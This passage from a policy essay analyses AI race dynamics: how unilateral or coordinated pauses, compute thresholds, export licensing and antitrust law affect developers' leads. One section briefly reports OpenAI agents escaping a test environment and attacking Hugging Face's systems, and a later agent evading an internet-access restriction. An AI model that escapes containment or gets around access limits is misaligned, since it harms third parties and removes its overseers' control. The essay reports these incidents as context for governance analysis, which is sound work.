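The middle row is probably the most realistic, because B can keep learning from models that A released before the pause. B then catches up as fast as before but finds it harder to pull ahead.

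If American developers instead keep working but hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers have six months' less material to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. It expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. By the formula used for the chip embargo, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead.

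These estimates apply when all the leading American developers slow down. If only one does, the others can overtake it, and Chinese developers can copy them instead. Chinese developers' dependence on American ones is therefore a much better argument for a national rule than for a pause by a single company.

Opponents of national AI rules say such rules would hand the lead to foreign rivals. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the lead is too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. But a short lead is also easy to lose, so this evidence can support either side. Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty.

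Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the opposite premise, that the American lead is large. It says the United States has ten times as much compute as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. This is convincing for testing and reporting requirements, but would not be for a rule that stopped training for a year.

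### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily with an equally strong promise.

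Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

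In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides competition. The first was that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not show that they would help someone make a weapon. The second was that Anthropic doubted any company could meet the strictest requirements without help. The RAND Corporation had described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

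In an appendix, Anthropic makes two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do.

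Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor is careless. A pause would set a developer back the most in such a race, and one is likely, with several developers a few months apart. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic has promised to give up only part of a comfortable lead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. A promise means little if the company rewrites it once competition makes it hard to keep. Anthropic could answer that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher risk levels. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but so can every other developer. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

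### The training pauses of 2026

Both leading American developers paused some of their work in 2026 after failures of their own. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

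OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Competitors continued to release models. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run.

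OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

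The timing does not show that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Developers need months to train and test a model, so most of the work on these releases must have come before the pauses. If the pauses slowed OpenAI, the delay would appear in later models, and outsiders cannot measure it. The August pause was also partial and very short compared with a lead of several months. It shows that a company will unilaterally stop some work when its own systems fail, but not that it would give up first place.

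### A licence requirement for one company

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order included foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

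The government was concerned that there might be a way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The department dropped the requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and users began to regain access the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the commitments included steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities.

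The order restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic lost sales rather than the means to train new models. Its customers were more like an embargoed army. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

According to Fortune (2026), the government also made OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that the model had capabilities like those that led to the order to Anthropic. This made the treatment of the two companies less unequal, but officials decided each case separately. A company that cannot tell whether its competitors will face the same rule has a reason to keep quiet about what its models can do.

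### Who falls below a size threshold

A law can restrict some AI developers and not others by setting a threshold, without naming any company. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

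DeepSeek's V3 shows who can fall below such limits. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, the short pieces into which developers divide text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

That is a third of the EU's threshold, though the model competed with many of the most advanced models when it came out. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. The EU's rules also apply to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, so being Chinese would not exempt DeepSeek.

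A fixed compute threshold favours followers. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer seven months behind can match the leader's model with about half the compute. The leader might use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and fall under California's law, while the follower gets the same capability from 0.8 × 10²⁶ and is not covered.

A revenue threshold leaves out a different group, developers with plenty of funding but no sales. In 2025, for example, the start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars to build very powerful AI but had nothing to sell. Exempting small companies makes sense when their models are weak, but revenue is a poor guide to what an unreleased model can do. Some start-ups also say the exemptions save them little work, according to Lawfare, perhaps because customers expect them to meet the same standards.

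So far these laws have mostly required developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents. These duties take staff time but hardly slow model training. The threshold would matter far more if a legislature used it to decide which developers had to stop training models.

### Conditional and joint commitments

A developer can avoid the disadvantage of a one-sided pause by promising to stop only if its competitors stop too. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this offer with a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would.

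In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among the people building AI that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk starting one alone.

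In his essay of 12 September, Amodei turned this view into a plan. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that its employees have, so they could check how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask anyone to halt training altogether.

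Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for other developers to do the same. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would let them in too. This was a sensible place to start, because a developer that admits evaluators loses little of its lead even if its rivals refuse. It would lose much more by limiting its pace of development, and neither company promised to do that alone.

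President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. But on 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is less one-sided because it applies to several direct competitors, but it is voluntary and its reported terms do not limit the pace of development.

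A conditional promise works only if the other side would rather stop than win. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, both sides would prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat, a problem that inspections can solve. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it, because the laggard values winning more than it fears losing control of AI. In the model, this laggard stops only when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not make it willing to stop.

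### Antitrust law and the fear of a cartel

An agreement among competitors to stop developing products looks much like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the companies' reasons.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. The proposal has four versions, and Felstead explains how the legal risk differs among them. If every company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact among the companies carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's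 failed test would still stop another's work. A law requiring all the companies to pause would largely remove the risk.

Arguing that the pact makes the public safer may not help. Felstead cites an association of engineers that defended its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. He concedes that a court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Holland & Knight adds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

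Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning.

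This suspicion has some basis. If A and B both slow to half speed, B needs eight months instead of four to reach A's present position. Equal limits therefore double A's lead in calendar time, much as the equal embargo on Yugoslavia preserved the advantage of the side that was already armed. A pact could set looser limits for followers, as the Dayton agreement set different limits for each party, but the leader would then have to accept a smaller lead.

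The objection is strongest against limits that companies negotiate in private. A government could set the limits itself, publish them and let smaller developers continue until their models reached the same capabilities. Felstead favours a narrow exemption with conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Inspections and developers outside the pact

Each party to a pact also needs to know that the others have stopped. If B secretly continues at its old pace, it gains a month on A for every month it escapes detection. With a four-month lead, A can tolerate two months of undetected cheating and still be two months ahead. Evenly matched developers have no such margin, so a pact between close competitors needs much faster inspections.

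Arms control offers only limited guidance. The New Indian Express points out that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI, capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference because they would work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do. They would need to understand the research and have access to every site where the company trained models.

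The evaluators also have to be independent. The American Conservative reports that METR, the testing organisation Amodei named as an example, receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A competitor deciding whether to pause would have reason to prefer evaluators chosen by a government, though neither fact shows that an evaluation was wrong.

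Developers outside the pact are the hardest problem, because the members' lead over them limits how long a joint pause can last. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation to protect the lead over China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This could give the members more time, but it makes the last step of his plan harder. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from AI governance. China has less reason to join a pact whose other members are trying to keep it behind, unless it fears the technology for its own reasons.
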